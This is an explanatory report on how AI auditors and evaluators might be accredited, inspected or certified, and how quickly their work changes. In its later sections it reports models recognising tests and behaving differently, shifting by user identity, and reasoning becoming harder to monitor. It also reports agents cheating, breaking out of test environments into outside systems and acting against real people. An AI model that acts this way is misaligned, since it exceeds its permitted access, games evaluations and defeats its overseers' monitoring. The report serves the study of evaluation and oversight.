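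Laboratory accreditation suits the tester's part of the job better than the auditor's. For auditors, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 in 2025, which sets requirements for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which a company controls its use of AI. A certification body must define the competence it needs in both AI and auditing, and show that each team it assigns collectively has it. An accreditor reviews the team's files and accompanies it on an audit. A team that met this standard should notice if a developer's committee had approved one version of a model but its staff had tested another. The team might not know whether the model could help an extortion gang, because a company with a dangerous product can still have a sound management system.

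A firm that did the whole hospital engagement might therefore need both kinds of accreditation, and neither would cover how the three specialists agreed on what their findings meant. Flexible scopes weaken the British government's objection that too few technical standards exist for accrediting firms, since a laboratory can be accredited for methods it developed itself. They don't remove the objection, because the technical assessor still needs some basis for deciding that a laboratory's own test of a model is sound.

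### Inspecting finished audits

An accreditor mainly assesses whether a firm can do good work, while financial regulators also check whether it has done so. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years.

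Inspectors pick some audits at random but most because they look risky, and they concentrate on the parts where mistakes are most likely. They read the working papers, question the audit team and notify the firm of apparent failures in writing. The published report describes each audit in which the firm had too little evidence to support its opinion. Criticisms of the firm's quality control system stay confidential if the firm fixes the problems within a year. In serious cases the board can fine a firm, bar individuals or revoke the registration a firm needs to audit listed companies.

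PCAOB staff reported that about 34 per cent of the audits they inspected in 2021 had at least one such deficiency. The figure rose to 40 per cent in 2022 and 46 per cent in 2023, then fell to 39 per cent in 2024. At the four largest US firms, it fell from 26 per cent in 2023 to 20 per cent in 2024.

A deficiency in these figures means that the auditor did not gather enough evidence, and the company's accounts may still have been correct. The rates also don't describe audits in general, because inspectors favour those more likely to have problems. Suppose a firm carries out 40 risky audits, half of them deficient, and 160 ordinary ones, a tenth of them deficient. Its true deficiency rate is 18 per cent. If inspectors choose 15 risky audits and 5 ordinary ones, they can expect to find 8 deficient, or 40 per cent. If they choose 10 of each the next year, they can expect 30 per cent, although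 the firm has not improved. And because inspectors review only parts of an audit, one with no reported deficiency may still be deficient in the parts they didn't review.

Firms also have a motive to find out which audits inspectors will examine. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million after staff used stolen information about forthcoming inspections to alter the records of past audits. Financial audit is also weak evidence that inspection can replace personal credentials. American accountants must pass an exam and obtain a state licence before they can sign an audit, so the PCAOB inspects the work of people the states have already screened.

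Inspectors of AI audits could rerun the firm's tests, since a test of a model is largely software. This would give them an advantage over PCAOB inspectors, who mostly review what the auditors wrote down. If the firm in the hospital engagement had passed off its score with internet access, 36 tasks solved, as the score without it, an inspector who reran the test without access and got 29 would know to ask about the settings. Such a check takes days rather than months and doesn't depend on the quality of the firm's paperwork.

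But the inspector needs the same model, the same tasks and the auditor's notes, and any of these may be gone. The developer may have replaced the model several times before the inspection. In Illinois, developers must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards, but the audit provisions don't require them to keep a copy of the version that was tested. The act also lets developers restrict auditors' note-taking and stop them from copying or removing materials. Developers have good reasons to protect their secrets, but an auditor who can't take notes away has no working papers to inspect. A law that relied on inspection would have to make developers store the evidence and let inspectors in to examine it.

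Inspectors would also have very few audits to examine. Suppose six developers each have one audit a year and three firms share the work equally. If three inspectors each spent four weeks on every audit, they would use 72 working weeks a year, less than two full-time posts. They could therefore examine every audit and avoid the distortions of sampling, but they would learn only slowly how reliable each firm was. After five years a firm would have completed ten audits, and even if all ten were sound, its true failure rate could be as high as 26 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). By then, the oldest audits would concern models and methods no longer in use. For some years, inspections would be more useful for finding faults in particular audits than for deciding which firm to hire.

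### Who would do the overseeing

Several groups want a permanent body to take on these tasks. In the scheme by Brundage and colleagues, an oversight body could revoke the credentials of organisations as well as individuals. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, and the government would oversee those firms directly. Developers who opted in would fund the system through fees, and the clearinghouse would assign auditors to developers.

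The boldest part of the plan is assigning auditors instead of letting developers choose them. A firm that depends on the developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, even if its staff are skilled. Illinois and California forbid payment that depends on an audit's result, but a developer can still hire a different auditor the next year.

A large experiment supports taking that choice away. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. The auditors in this group were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and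 the factories then polluted less. The auditors already knew how to measure pollution, so the change improved their honesty rather than their skill. Because the researchers made several changes at once, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Repeating a measurement is also much easier when everyone agrees on how to take it.

The clearinghouse would also face political problems. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence and weakened their expertise, and concludes that Congress should have agencies oversee private auditors rather than test models themselves. Yet an agency that accredits auditors and assigns their work could also come under pressure, for example to keep a critical auditor away from a favoured company. Because fees would be voluntary, the developers most worried about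 a strict auditor could stay out. Congress has shown some interest in independent verification. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, includes a subtitle on it.

The market may produce partial substitutes sooner. Desai describes a joint offering from AIUC, which runs a certification for AI agents, and the AICPA, the American accountants' association. It combines an accountant's examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. This brings together the two kinds of skill an AI audit needs, and the quarterly schedule is closer to the pace of the technology. However, the developer is still the customer, and the quality of the tests depends on the people who design them.

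### Whether the problem returns one level up

Accreditors and inspectors must know what good work looks like. If the field can't yet say what makes an AI evaluator competent, it probably can't say what makes an inspector of evaluators competent either. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to, and finds little agreement about the main risks. An accreditor may therefore be able to confirm only that a firm followed its own procedures. PCAOB inspectors can compare an audit with detailed written standards, while an inspector of AI audits would often have to rely on personal judgement. The inspectors would probably also come from the same small group of experts as the evaluators and share their blind spots.

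Reading the file does not guarantee that an inspector will find what is wrong. The auditors in Shenoy and colleagues' trial had complete records to check, as an inspector would, and their detection rate was still low. That result gives little support to defenders who argue that checking work is easier than doing it, though an inspector might do better with more time and the right to question the team.

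Some checks can reveal a problem even when the inspector doesn't know the right answer. Suppose an oversight body has a second firm test the hospital model with 50 tasks of its own. The model solves 17 of them, or 34 per cent, compared with 58 per cent in the original firm's test. The gap of 24 points is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Either one firm made a mistake or the result depends heavily on whose tasks are used, and a client would want to know either way. Laboratories routinely make such comparisons under ISO/IEC 17025. Even if the two firms had agreed, though, they could both have been wrong in the same way.

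Incidents provide a check on auditors' work that doesn't depend on experts' opinions. Mascellino reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, including four cases in which Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems without permission. After such an incident, an oversight body could review any earlier audit of the same controls to see what the auditor had examined and whether another firm's methods would have caught the fault. Air accident investigators learn in much the same way. But the oversight body would learn this only after the harm, and a lucky firm with poor methods may go years without an incident.

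Qualifying organisations and inspecting their work also reduces the number of people whose competence has to be judged directly. A certifying body has to judge hundreds of strangers by an exam, and on the earlier estimate it would need 47 experts to build one. An oversight body for six developers could begin with two or three inspectors, watch them work on real cases and replace any who missed what others found. It would still have to choose those first inspectors without an agreed standard and pay them enough to turn down jobs at the companies whose audits they inspect.

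## The case for not certifying AI evaluators yet

An oversight body with no agreed standard for choosing its first inspectors could also decide to wait, and so could a certifying body. A credential implies that its holder has mastered a settled body of practice, but much of the work doesn't have one yet. Until it does, the credential shows only that the holder can do what one panel favoured in a particular year.

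The UK government supports an eventual AI assurance profession, but says in its roadmap that establishing a regulated industry body and a professional standard immediately "may be premature". Opponents of early certification fear that it would preserve immature methods, give buyers false assurance and keep out people whose unusual skills help them find new problems.

Once a certifying body has written questions about a method, and candidates have paid to learn it, both have a reason to keep it in use. Yet even leading evaluators sometimes have to change their methods quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, gave AI agents internet access in a cyberattack test because real attackers have it. In a few runs, the agents took action against real people. The institute reported this in August 2026 and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By October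 it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed how it designed them, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An exam written that June might have given marks for allowing internet access because it made the test more realistic. Supporters of certification could fairly answer that containing a dangerous test is exactly what a minimum standard should cover.

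A weak credential can leave buyers worse off than no credential, mainly when they rely on it instead of a better check. In an invented example, 60 of every 100 people offering to evaluate AI systems are competent, and an exam based on immature methods passes 80 per cent of them and 60 per cent of the others. This means 48 competent people and 24 incompetent ones pass, so a buyer who picks a certified evaluator at random has a 67 per cent chance of getting a competent one, compared with 60 per cent without the exam. A careful buyer who reads evaluators' past reports would accept 90 per cent of the competent people and 30 per cent of the others, which gives her an 82 per cent chance without the exam. If she stops reading reports because she trusts the certificate, her chance falls to 67 per cent. If she uses both checks, and their errors are unrelated, it rises to 86 per cent.

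### What practitioners think of certification

Practitioners share many of these worries, though few of them want to wait. In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) asked what it would take to turn AI assurance into a profession. For the study, a joint project of the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, they held 15 semi-structured interviews between November 2024 and February 2025 with people who audited algorithms, tested models, worked on technical standards, or sold training or certification. Named interviewees include Shea Brown of BABL AI and Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity, whose organisations both certify AI auditors, and Christopher Painter of METR, which tests advanced models.

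The interviewees broadly agreed that the work requires technical knowledge, legal fluency and risk management experience, and that a team should combine them because few individuals have all three. They disagreed about what the work consists of. Some, especially those with a background in financial services, wanted to reserve the word "audit" for a precisely defined examination, while others used it as shorthand. One practitioner said that methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.

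Nearly all of them thought some form of certification or accreditation would help, but they disagreed about who should award it, and many suggested their own organisation. They also described several ways it could fail. Buyers who can't judge an evaluator may be no better at judging a certificate. Experienced people with plenty of work have little reason to sit an exam, and if they stay away, the certificate could mark its holders as beginners. Someone with a general certificate might clear a medical or financial product without understanding the risks specific to that field. A certificate can also lose its value when the law changes, even if the technology doesn't.

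Several interviewees said New York City had made an inadequate method official. The city requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools and prescribes the impact ratio, the same comparison of selection rates that the four-fifths rule uses. A tool that chose applicants by tossing a coin would select about half of every group and score close to a perfect 1, but it would be useless for finding good employees. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes the law as apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. Some interviewees still defended the law as a step towards making audits normal.

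Groves and colleagues do not conclude that certification should wait. They write that the lack of definitive evidence "should not delay efforts" to reduce risk through assurance. They recommend modular tracks, for example in technical testing, risk management and law, which a professional could add over time. They also want practitioners to work out which competencies apply to all AI systems and which apply only in particular settings. They call on governments to fund training, and on standards bodies to write specific standards as well as general ones, supported by research into whether the recommended metrics are valid. Their other recommendations are to help companies that buy and adapt AI to use assurance, to show clients how it serves their business as well as accountability, and to build professional norms and an ethical culture.

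The study therefore supports most of the premises for waiting but rejects the conclusion. Its interviewees' enthusiasm is weak evidence that certification would work, since there were only 15 of them and several were selling certificates. Their doubts deserve more weight because some went against the speaker's own interest. One interviewee who was invested in certification said that some certificates "just look nice" and that it is hard to know which ones imply ability.

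### Certifying a system and certifying a person

The best-known official judgement that the science is immature was about AI systems rather than the people who test them. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025, the AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) described the science as "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. The institute could not claim that its elicitation came close to what a determined user could get out of a model. It also did not know how far quick automated tests could stand in for slower tests by experts.

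The AI Security Institute has since concentrated on writing down good practice. Its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents guidance developed with other governments as a first document, and says that later ones will pay particular attention to agents. In October, its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. The institute now wants to help establish best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", but is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. This position is more constructive than the early one, but it is still far from certifying that a model is safe, and it leaves open whether anyone should certify evaluators.

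A person can be competent in an immature science. A weather forecaster in 1950 could not reliably predict the weather a week ahead, but a good one knew this and said so. An AI evaluator could likewise earn a certificate for running today's tests properly and claiming no more than the results support.

However, the public may confuse the two kinds of certification. Groves and colleagues cite a UK survey in which 53 per cent of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools had to be certified before reaching the market. Many of them would probably take "tested by a certified evaluator" to mean "certified safe". Even excellent evaluators could not justify that impression by themselves. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the study, has since argued that outside testing alone won't make the most advanced models safe (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company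 Behavior*, 2026).

### Who a credential would keep out

A compulsory credential makes a field more expensive to enter, and it is most likely to deter people who would seldom use it. Suppose a licence lasts three years and requires $3,000 in fees and 150 hours of study, worth $100 an hour to the candidate, for a total cost of $18,000. That is $300 per evaluation for a full-time evaluator who works on 60 in those three years. A microbiologist who would have helped with three faces a cost of $6,000 for each and will probably decline. Yet occasional contributors may notice what regular evaluators miss. Groves and colleagues give the example of experts in how bias arises in housing markets, who may be well placed to design fairness tests for software that allocates housing.

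Research on licensed occupations suggests that such effects can be large. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung (2019), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, compared areas on either side of US state borders where licensing laws differed. They found that licensing an occupation reduced the supply of workers by an average of 17 to 27 per cent. Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, also found that licensing reduced employment and raised wages. Consumers valued licensed work more, which made up for about 80 per cent of the higher prices they paid. But workers and consumers together lost about 12 per cent of the benefit the occupation would otherwise have given them.

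By contrast, Beth Redbird (2017) examined 30 years of data on some 300 occupations in *The New Closed Shop?* and found that licensing neither limited competition nor raised wages. She argued that it creates formal routes into an occupation that especially help historically excluded groups. All three studies concern mostly established jobs, so their figures may not apply to AI evaluators. But in such a small field, losing even a few rare specialists could matter more than the percentages suggest.

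Voluntary certification is less restrictive than licensing. Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that customers who can't judge practitioners need only better information, which certification can provide without barring anyone from the work. In a US survey that Kleiner and Alan Krueger reported in 2013, licensed workers earned about 18 per cent more than comparable unlicensed ones, while the difference for government certification was much smaller.

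The economic argument is therefore much stronger against a licence than against a voluntary certificate. But a voluntary certificate can become compulsory in practice, and demanding rules can favour large firms. One interviewee in *Going pro?* complained that the audit requirements in the EU's Digital Services Act had largely handed the market to the biggest accounting and consulting firms. Even a voluntary scheme can be too expensive for small firms. The UK government cites the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. Approval takes six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost.

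### Whether waiting is possible

Supporters of certification reply that the market already certifies evaluators by reputation. A well-known former employer serves as a credential, and someone without such connections has no exam that would let her prove herself. This may exclude more people with unusual backgrounds than a modest, inexpensive test would. Supporters also argue that if careful bodies wait, they leave the market to less careful ones. Commercial certificates are already on sale, and in September 2025 the UK government found that their quality was difficult to establish and that none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

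Illinois will require auditors with "demonstrated competence" whether or not anyone has defined it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that claims about AI safety rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they choose. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators. The signers may not have wanted personal certificates, since a standard can also cover independence, access or the quality of reports.

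A provisional credential could meet some of the objections on both sides. The certificate might state that its holder passed an exam in January 2027 on automated tests of language models. It would also state that the exam did not cover AI agents or predictions of how a model will behave in use, that the certificate expires in December, and that holding it is not evidence that any system is safe. Buyers could use it to rule out people who make elementary mistakes, and still ask evaluators for their past reports.

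The scheme itself could have an expiry date. For example, the certifying body could commit to stopping certification at the end of 2028 unless it has published evidence that certified evaluators do better work than uncertified ones. Training firms and certificate holders would lobby for an extension, so the rules should make closure automatic unless an independent reviewer accepts the evidence.

A certificate's stated limits protect only people who read them. Desai warns that customers might mistake a narrow assessment's findings for a broad endorsement, and they could misread a certificate the same way. The certifying body could forbid holders to advertise the title without its limits, but it would then have to police holders' websites and sales brochures. Despite these problems, a provisional certificate seems better than the commercial ones already on sale, as long as it stays voluntary.

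### What would be enough to begin

People who want to delay certification should be able to say what evidence would persuade them to start. If their objection is that the science is immature, they could ask for evidence that competent teams working separately usually reach the same conclusion about the same system. A government institute could test this by giving three teams the same model, access and question, such as whether the model would help a gang attack a hospital. If the teams' conclusions differed mainly because they had chosen different methods, an examiner would have no sound basis for failing a candidate who preferred one of those methods.

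To answer the worry about false assurance, the certifying body would need to show that people who pass its exam are better evaluators. It should compare them with people who fail and with experienced practitioners who never sat the exam. Otherwise it could be certifying people who simply had time to study. A trial with buyers could also show whether they understood the certificate's limits and kept making their own enquiries.

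Someone without a certificate to sell would also have to oversee the scheme, and a body with authority to investigate malpractice would have to be able to withdraw certificates. Two interviewees in *Going pro?* suggested that regulators could do this enforcement. To keep entry open, governments and large buyers would have to wait for the evidence before making the certificate compulsory, and even then let uncertified specialists contribute to evaluations.

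Many established professions probably began certifying people before they could meet all these conditions. Some parts of an AI evaluator's work also come closer to meeting them than others. A certifying body could start with automated tests of language models, for which official guidance exists, and leave agents out until evaluators agree on how to test them. If opponents of early certification accepted this, the remaining dispute would mainly be about how much the first certificate should cover.

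## How much of an evaluator's work changes within a year

How much a first certificate can cover depends partly on how long its contents will stay accurate. People who favour frequent job analysis assume the work changes slowly enough for a survey to describe it. Those who favour a lasting core certificate assume a large part of the work hardly changes, while those who would wait to introduce one suspect too little of the work has settled. Nobody has measured how fast AI evaluators' work changes, and people can easily assume the job changes as fast as AI does.

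### Models, threats, techniques and judgements

Models change fastest. In two years the AI Security Institute studied more than 30 advanced systems, about one every three and a half weeks. But a new model doesn't necessarily change the evaluator's job. Suppose the developer in the hospital engagement releases a successor to its model and hires the same firm again. The tester runs the same 50 tasks, the specialist grades a sample by hand, and the auditor compares version numbers. The score rises from 29 to 41, which may change the conclusion, but nobody on the team has to learn anything new. Even if the model solved all 50, the tester would only have to write harder tasks, and already knows how to do that.

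The threats evaluators study change more slowly. In 2024 the AI Security Institute prioritised chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems, and the strength of safeguards. Evaluators still work on all of these, but within about a year of starting work the institute also began to consider criminal misuse and social destabilisation. In October 2026 it warned that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model. An evaluator who used to test models just before release may therefore have to test models that only the developer's staff can use.

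Techniques can change within months, while the judgements behind them change least. In 2024, for example, the institute listed internet access among the ways to bring out a model's abilities. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advised evaluators to turn it off unless a test needs it, because models look up the answers. By October the institute had tightened its own controls after its agents acted against real people. Throughout, evaluators were judging what access a model needs for its result to be meaningful, though the last change also required them to consider the safety of people outside the test.

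### What official guidance kept, added and dropped

The table gives a rough idea of how far practice has moved by comparing what the AI Security Institute described in 2024 with what the network recommended in July 2026. Neither body has published such a comparison, so the author chose the practices and reached the verdicts.

| Practice | 2024 | July 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what a test should measure | Link each test to a route to harm | Define the ability precisely and in advance | Kept |
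| Comparing results with a baseline | People or other models, for every test | People or AI, depending on the purpose | Kept |
| Separating tuning tasks from scored tasks | Two sets | Three sets | Kept, in more detail |
| Checking automatic graders against people | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Writing down the plan before testing | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Choosing the model's settings | Prompts and randomness | Also reasoning effort and which company runs the model | Added |
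| Looking for cheating | Not mentioned | Read transcripts and scan them with software | Added |
| Looking for signs that the model recognised the test | Not mentioned | Report any signs; finding none does not rule it out | Added |
| Checking for a degraded copy of the model | Not mentioned | Compare early results with published scores | Added |
| Internet access | A way to bring out abilities | Off unless essential | Changed |
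| Further training to bring out abilities | Yes | Not among the settings listed | Possibly dropped |
| Red-teaming, agent tests and studies of human users | Included | Outside the document's scope | Not comparable |

Further training is the only practice that may have disappeared, and even that is doubtful because the network was writing for outside evaluators, who often lack the model access that further training requires.

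The table probably overstates how much was added. The institute was describing its own approach to start a conversation, while the network was instructing newcomers and had more reason to be explicit. Careful testers may well have looked for cheating in 2024 without mentioning it. Reasoning effort is more clearly new, because few models offered such a setting then.

The table also understates the change somewhat, because exam questions are more specific than general advice. A 2024 question might have given full marks for splitting the tasks into two sets, but the network now recommends three where possible. Still, this evidence suggests that an exam based on the 2024 guidance would now be more incomplete than wrong. The earlier model of exam calendars counted only questions that go out of date, so it may have overstated that problem while omitting the problem of missing questions. A body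 whose exam is incomplete has to add questions and tell existing certificate holders what is new.

### Models that react to the tester

The 2024 guidance mentioned that somebody might manipulate a system into failing particular tests, but evaluators now also have to consider that a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study by the MATS research programme and Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation. The researchers used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and found leading models surprisingly good at distinguishing tests from real conversations.

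Models can also respond to who is testing them. In an August 2026 study published by Transluce, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave models the same tasks under 280 user identities. The identities belonged to prominent people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities, and ordinary Americans. When the user appeared to be a prominent AI figure, Claude models reported an average of 1.4 percentage points less confidence that they would act as they had said, and they graded answers slightly more harshly. Some individuals' identities produced much larger shifts. When the researchers tried one prominent person's identity on 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence.

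The shifts were not consistently larger or smaller in newer models, but they were harder to notice. Two earlier models mentioned the user's identity in 64 and 30 per cent of their visible reasoning, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3 per cent. One recent Gemini model was an exception, at 63 per cent. Zhong and colleagues did not find the effects obviously harmful in the situations they tested, but they are concerned that many evaluations use made-up names and companies and could miss behaviour that appears only with real and important people.

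Evaluators therefore have to account for the tester's identity. They need to find out what information about the user their software sends to the model, since at least one popular coding tool passes on the account's email address, and repeat some of the test under an ordinary user's identity. Most audits would still miss small effects. If identity shifted a success rate near 50 per cent by 1.4 points, an evaluator would need roughly 10,000 tasks under each identity to distinguish the shift from chance. Keeping the tester's identity out of the test is easier, but it doesn't show how the model would treat a user it recognises. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the researchers, told Krywko that "we don't really know how to solve it as a field".

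### Visible reasoning as weaker evidence

Many models write out their intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that these steps be monitored for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that this opportunity might be fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI still found grounds for reassurance in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, because a model that can't control what it writes should have trouble hiding what it is doing.

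OpenAI's researchers were less optimistic eight months later. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), they studied how well models solve problems without writing out the steps, and how well models can control what the steps show. Better basic training raised the first ability, and some later training methods could raise the second. The researchers call these imperfect measures, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported related results from the AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of models in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. Many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

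An evaluator can no longer assume that silence in the reasoning is reassuring, and has to work out how much it is worth. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that a model did or did not recognise her. If models that recognise a tester say so 64 per cent of the time, and models that don't never do, then silence lowers the probability of recognition from 50 per cent to

(0.5 × 0.36) ÷ (0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5) ≈ 26 per cent

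An evaluator may start out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a cue changed a model's behaviour. If models mention such cues in their reasoning only 2 per cent of the time, finding no mention lowers her estimate to 49 per cent, so she learns almost nothing from the transcript. To use the reasoning as evidence, she has to estimate how often the model she is testing mentions the cues that affect it. She could plant a cue that changes the model's behaviour and count how often its reasoning mentions the cue.

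This change took about 17 months, from the warning in July 2025 to the institute's results. A 2025 report that relied on clean reasoning may have been sound for the model it evaluated, but a client would be wrong to apply the same inference to that model's successor.

### From single answers to long tasks

The institute was already testing agents in 2024, mostly by having them find a hidden piece of text in a target computer system. It had not decided whether to build more of these narrow tasks or larger, more realistic ones. The network left agents out of its July 2026 guidance because they raise further problems, including their reliability, the design of the software around them and their isolation from other systems.

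A gain of three points on short questions can nearly double an agent's success on a long task. If an agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent and irreversible, it completes a 20-step task 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). At 98 per cent per step, it completes the task 67 per cent of the time. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, so an evaluator can't rely on this formula and has to test the long task itself.

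Agents also need supervision while they work. Testers can read single answers the next day, but an agent may do something harmful before anyone opens the transcript. The AI Security Institute describes a cyber test that was impossible to solve because staff had set it up incorrectly. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

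The more serious incident, in which the institute's agents acted against real people, changed its evaluators' work within about two months. By 1 October, several of the institute's teams, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, had completed a first phase of new security measures that let it resume most testing. Isolating dangerous software and monitoring it live are familiar skills in computer security, but a tester who came from statistics would have had a lot to learn.

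### What evaluators still have to do

Evaluators still have to define the claim they are testing. "The model is honest" was too vague in 2024, and it is even less useful if honesty varies with the user. An evaluator can test a claim about how often the model gives false answers to ordinary customers. The network points out that the EU's 2025 code of practice likewise requires evaluations to be reproducible and their results to hold both within the test and outside it.

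Controls matter as much as before. Zhong and colleagues gave invented people the same employers as the prominent ones so they could separate the effect of a name from the effect of an employer. Experimental psychologists have long used such matched comparisons.

The usual reasons to be cautious about numbers have not changed either. Anthropic's alignment researchers warn readers about their estimates of how often certain failures occur, because they had searched for interesting ones. The scenarios also tended to suit the models used in the search, so a different model may score better only because nobody found the version of a scenario that would make it fail.

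Perhaps the most durable skill is recognizing when a failure to find a behavior doesn't show that the behavior is absent. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, after testing Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that the model's low deception rates were partly due to its awareness of being tested. The AI Security Institute applied the same reasoning to software that searches transcripts for cheating. It ran the software on cases of cheating that people had already identified, estimated how many the software missed, and described the resulting counts as lower bounds. If such software catches 40 of 50 known cases, or 80%, and correctly flags 24 runs in a new test, a better estimate of the true number is 24 ÷ 0.8, or 30. Even that may be too low, because the known cases include only those that people spotted.

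### The same competency in a new setting

Lasting skills only partly prepare people for changes like these. An evaluator who understood controls in 2024 had the principle she needed to deal with models that recognise their testers, so one could argue that she needed no new competencies and that a certificate in experimental design would have stayed useful. But a good statistician might never suspect that the model had received her email address.

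A practical test of whether a new application requires a new competency is how long an experienced evaluator needs to learn it. If an hour's briefing is enough, the competency is the same and a certifying body can notify its certificate holders of the change. If she needs months of training, the body should treat it as a new competency and examine evaluators on it. By this test, hiding the tester's identity is probably an old competency in a new setting, and containing an agent is probably a new one for testers without a background in security. Judging visible reasoning lies somewhere between, since the calculation is old but finding the right figures for it is still a research problem.

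### Skill turnover in other occupations

Economists have faced the same choice between counting new skills and measuring how hard they are to learn. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, compared US job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. For each occupation they calculated

skill change = Σ |share of advertisements listing the skill in 2019 − share in 2007|

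where the sum covers every skill that appeared in either year. They also adjusted for changes in the number of skills per advertisement. The average result was 3.01, as if three skills had gone from appearing in no advertisements to appearing in all of them. A typical advertisement lists nine.

In computer and mathematical jobs, 47 per cent of advertisements in 2019 asked for at least one skill that had been absent or very rare in 2007, compared with under 20 per cent in fields such as education and law. Only about 16 per cent of the 2007 advertisements for computer and mathematical jobs listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019. The 47 and 16 per cent figures use different cut-offs, so they are not strictly comparable, but they fit the pattern in the guidance for evaluators, where additions outnumber losses. About a third of the change across all occupations came from specific software, which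 suggests that a standard built around particular programs would go out of date faster than one that named none.

More recent figures are much higher. Lightcast's *The Speed of Skill Change* (2025) reports that 32 per cent of the skills for the average US job changed between 2021 and 2024, and that 75 per cent changed in the fastest-changing quarter of jobs. Lightcast's *The UK Skills Revolution* (2025) reports that 33 per cent of the top 20 skills for the average British job have changed since 2021. If the same share of the remaining original skills changes each year, 75 per cent over three years is equivalent to 37 per cent in the first year. If AI evaluation is like the fastest-changing quarter of jobs, 37 per cent would be a first guess for evaluators.

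The US report's figure for the average job would be a poor basis for a guess. It is an average of the scores, from 0 to 100, that Lightcast gives each occupation for how much its advertised skills changed. A biologist's score of 63 need not mean that 63 per cent of a biologist's skills are different. Lightcast also sells job-market data and benefits if employers worry about keeping up.

Counting skills can also mislead about who has most to learn. In *Low-Skilled Occupations Face the Highest Upskilling Pressure*, Tong, Wu and Evans (2021) analysed advertisements from the same source but measured the distance between skills, treating two as close if employers tend to ask for them in similar combinations. By Deming and Noray's count, computer programmers' skills had changed 2.75 times as much as those of food batchmakers, who run the machines that mix large quantities of food. Once Tong and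 colleagues allowed for distance, the batchmakers' skills had changed nearly five times as much as the programmers'. A programmer who learns another programming language has little new to learn, whereas a batchmaker who has to manage a database starts almost from nothing. They estimated the extra schooling at 11 days for the programmer and 51 for the batchmaker. These estimates are rough, because the correlation between distance and required education was only 0.15.

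AI evaluators may be like programmers, in that a count of the skills they use would show rapid turnover even though experienced people need only modest retraining. That would support a lasting core certificate with frequent short updates, but nobody has tested whether evaluators' work follows this pattern.

### Measuring turnover among AI evaluators

Too few advertisements for AI evaluators are posted for a certifying body to get a reliable result from Deming and Noray's formula. The formula adds up differences regardless of their direction, so chance fluctuations accumulate instead of cancelling out. Suppose employers post 87 advertisements a year, the number in the AI safety group that Rawat found, and each of 45 skills appears in a fifth of them. Even if the job did not change, the formula would give about 2.2 on average, not far below the 3.01 that Deming and Noray found for real change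 over 12 years. Reducing the chance result to 0.2 would take more than 10,000 advertisements a year. A body that ignored this could conclude from chance variation alone that its standard was out of date.

Asking the same evaluators each year which tasks they performed would give steadier figures. The body could also ask how long each new task took to learn, which would show how much it differs from earlier tasks more directly than the wording of advertisements does. The figures below are invented.

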